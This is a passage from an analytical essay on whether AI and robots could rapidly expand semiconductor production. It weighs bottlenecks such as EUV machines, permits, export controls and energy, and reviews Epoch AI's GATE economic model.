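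The most serious objection to rapid growth is that the scarcest input limits how fast production can grow. Robots might put up fab buildings in months and still have to wait for EUV machines. Making more of those machines requires more mirrors and light sources, which in turn require more of the specialised tools used to make them.

Davidson and colleagues give two replies. The first is that AI will automate the quickest parts of each loop first, and the resulting progress will help shorten the slow parts. The second is that the slow parts often contribute little to progress. Their examples come from software and chip technology, where, for instance, chip design matters more than basic materials science. The second reply is less convincing for chip production, because leading-edge fabs can't do without EUV machines. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that growth could slow if one essential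 kind of equipment improved slowly and had no substitute.

Their first reply is stronger, but the expansion it describes may take years to raise chip output. Suppose robots need two years to build a new mirror factory, ASML needs another year to make machines with the mirrors, and a chipmaker needs a year to install the machines and reach full output. The extra wafers then arrive after four years, even if the fab stands empty for most of that time. Output could grow quickly afterwards if robots had kept building mirror factories in the meantime. Long lead times could therefore rule out rapid growth during takeoff but still allow it later.

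AI could help sooner by spreading scarce skills. If AI learned what Zeiss's few mirror specialists know, it could guide many new workers. But much of this knowledge has probably never been written down, and Davidson and colleagues expect the same problem to delay the automation of chip research.

### Permits and politics

Faster construction also makes other delays a larger share of the total time. Suppose a fab takes 18 months to get permits and two years to build. If robots cut construction to six months, the total falls from 3.5 years to two, so building four times as fast saves less than half the time. Davidson and colleagues leave such obstacles out of their probabilities, and say the true chance of acceleration is therefore lower.

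Governments could also decide against an expansion on this scale. Davidson and Hadshar expect strong pressure to go ahead, since robots could make people much richer and rival states would want the military advantages. Countries with permissive rules and a strong industrial base, such as China, might move first. But export controls keep China from buying EUV machines, and other countries might tighten such controls if they feared losing a race. The countries where robots could build fastest might therefore lack the equipment for leading-edge fabs.

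### Energy and the rest of the economy

Davidson and colleagues estimate that chip production could grow by about five orders of magnitude using energy captured on Earth, and by another nine using all of the sun's output, captured in space. These are guesses about physical limits, and reaching the second would require an enormous amount of machinery.

A rough calculation supports the first figure. The AI chips installed by early 2026 had the computing power of about 15 million H100s, which would draw about 10 gigawatts at 700 watts each. One percent of the energy that Earth receives from the sun and radiates back into space is about 1.6 million gigawatts, or 160,000 times as much. Computing power could therefore grow by about five orders of magnitude before reaching this limit, even if chips never became more efficient. That would take 52 years at 22% a year, or 17 years at one doubling a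 year.

Energy supply could become a problem long before then. If the power used by AI chips doubled every year from 10 gigawatts, it would match the world's present energy use in less than 11 years. Robots would have to build power stations as well as fabs. A solar panel today takes roughly a year or more to generate the energy used to make it, so an industry powered entirely by new panels could not double in much less time than that until panels improved.

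Robots may have to expand the whole economy instead of chipmaking alone, because fabs need steel, chemicals and machine tools, whose makers need supplies of their own. In the early years, though, chipmakers could draw these from other industries, until chip sales reached Davidson's limit of 10% of world output.

That would take about eight years at 22% growth, but less than three if sales doubled every year. After that, the chip industry could grow only as fast as the rest of the economy. So the objection matters little for Davidson's estimate, but it would soon matter at the growth rates robots might make possible.

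### Epoch AI's model of the whole economy

*GATE* (2025), a paper by Epoch AI, models this economy-wide version of the loop. In it, an imaginary planner divides world output between consumption and investment in computing power, research and other capital.

The model has no fabs as such. Instead, computing power becomes more expensive if the world tries to add it quickly. With the default settings, the average price of new computing power, as a multiple of its price in small quantities, is

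*price multiple = ((1 + 2x)^4 − 1) / 8x*

where *x* is the computing power added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock. The 2 stands for a two-year adjustment time, which Epoch AI based on VerWey's data on fab construction. The exponent of 4 is a judgement. The model uses 2 for ordinary capital, and the paper reasons that chip supply must be harder to expand.

The model also assumes that the world loses 30% of its computing power each year as chips fail or become obsolete, so new chips must replace that 30% just to keep the total constant. The table shows the resulting price multiples at different growth rates.

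| Instantaneous growth of computing power | Added each year, as a share of the stock | Price multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 2.3 |
| 22% | 52% | 3.9 |
| 47% (Davidson's 22% for more chips plus 25% for better ones) | 77% | 6.6 |
| 69% (doubling every year) | 99% | 9.9 |
| 110% (tripling every year) | 140% | 18.5 |

These costs look too high to match recent growth. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, and buyers paid far less than 18 times the price of a single chip for each one. Much of that growth came from better chips and from production lines that companies had already built. The formula may be more realistic once chipmakers have used up these easier sources.

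But it may also be too generous, because it sets no upper limit on growth. Epoch AI reported, as a preliminary result from the model, that investment in computing power might exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level at the time. If spending were just enough for 22% growth and then rose fiftyfold, then by the formula the world would add about four times as much computing power each year as before, and the total would grow 6.5-fold in one year. Fabs probably couldn't supply that much, whatever buyers paid.

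Epoch AI reported that, in the model, the best investment in AI for 2025 would have been $25 trillion, compared with the $500 billion planned for Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project. The figure is high because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI able to do all their tasks would capture much of that value. But the planner in the basic model knows exactly how automation will progress, and real investors do not, so the $25 trillion is a better guide to the potential reward for building fabs than to what anyone will spend.

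Economists have had mixed reactions to the model. Golub, who reviewed it for Epoch AI, called it a rich framework for linking AI and investment and expected it to have a real impact. *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about the model, was more sceptical, especially of a default scenario in which the world economy grows 23% in 2027. That now looks almost certain to be wrong, since 2027 is less than three months away and world output normally grows about 3% a year. The mistaken date suggests that the model makes investment and automation happen too easily, though it doesn't refute the feedback loop.

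The GATE model can't show whether robots would make fab growth keep accelerating. It doesn't distinguish physical tasks from cognitive ones, so it can't represent a period in which AI designs chips but people still have to build the factories. It also leaves out technological progress outside AI software and computing hardware. Once AI can do every task, doubling the machines and computing power in the model roughly doubles output, and the growth rate levels off instead of rising.

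Davidson and colleagues expect growth to accelerate because they think robots would also improve robot technology. Epoch AI left out such improvements, the main cause of acceleration, partly because under many plausible settings they would make growth accelerate without limit, which its method can't handle. The two approaches differ on acceleration because of this omission, but they agree that robots could sustain rapid growth once they do all the work. Neither is based on data from an industry that builds itself.
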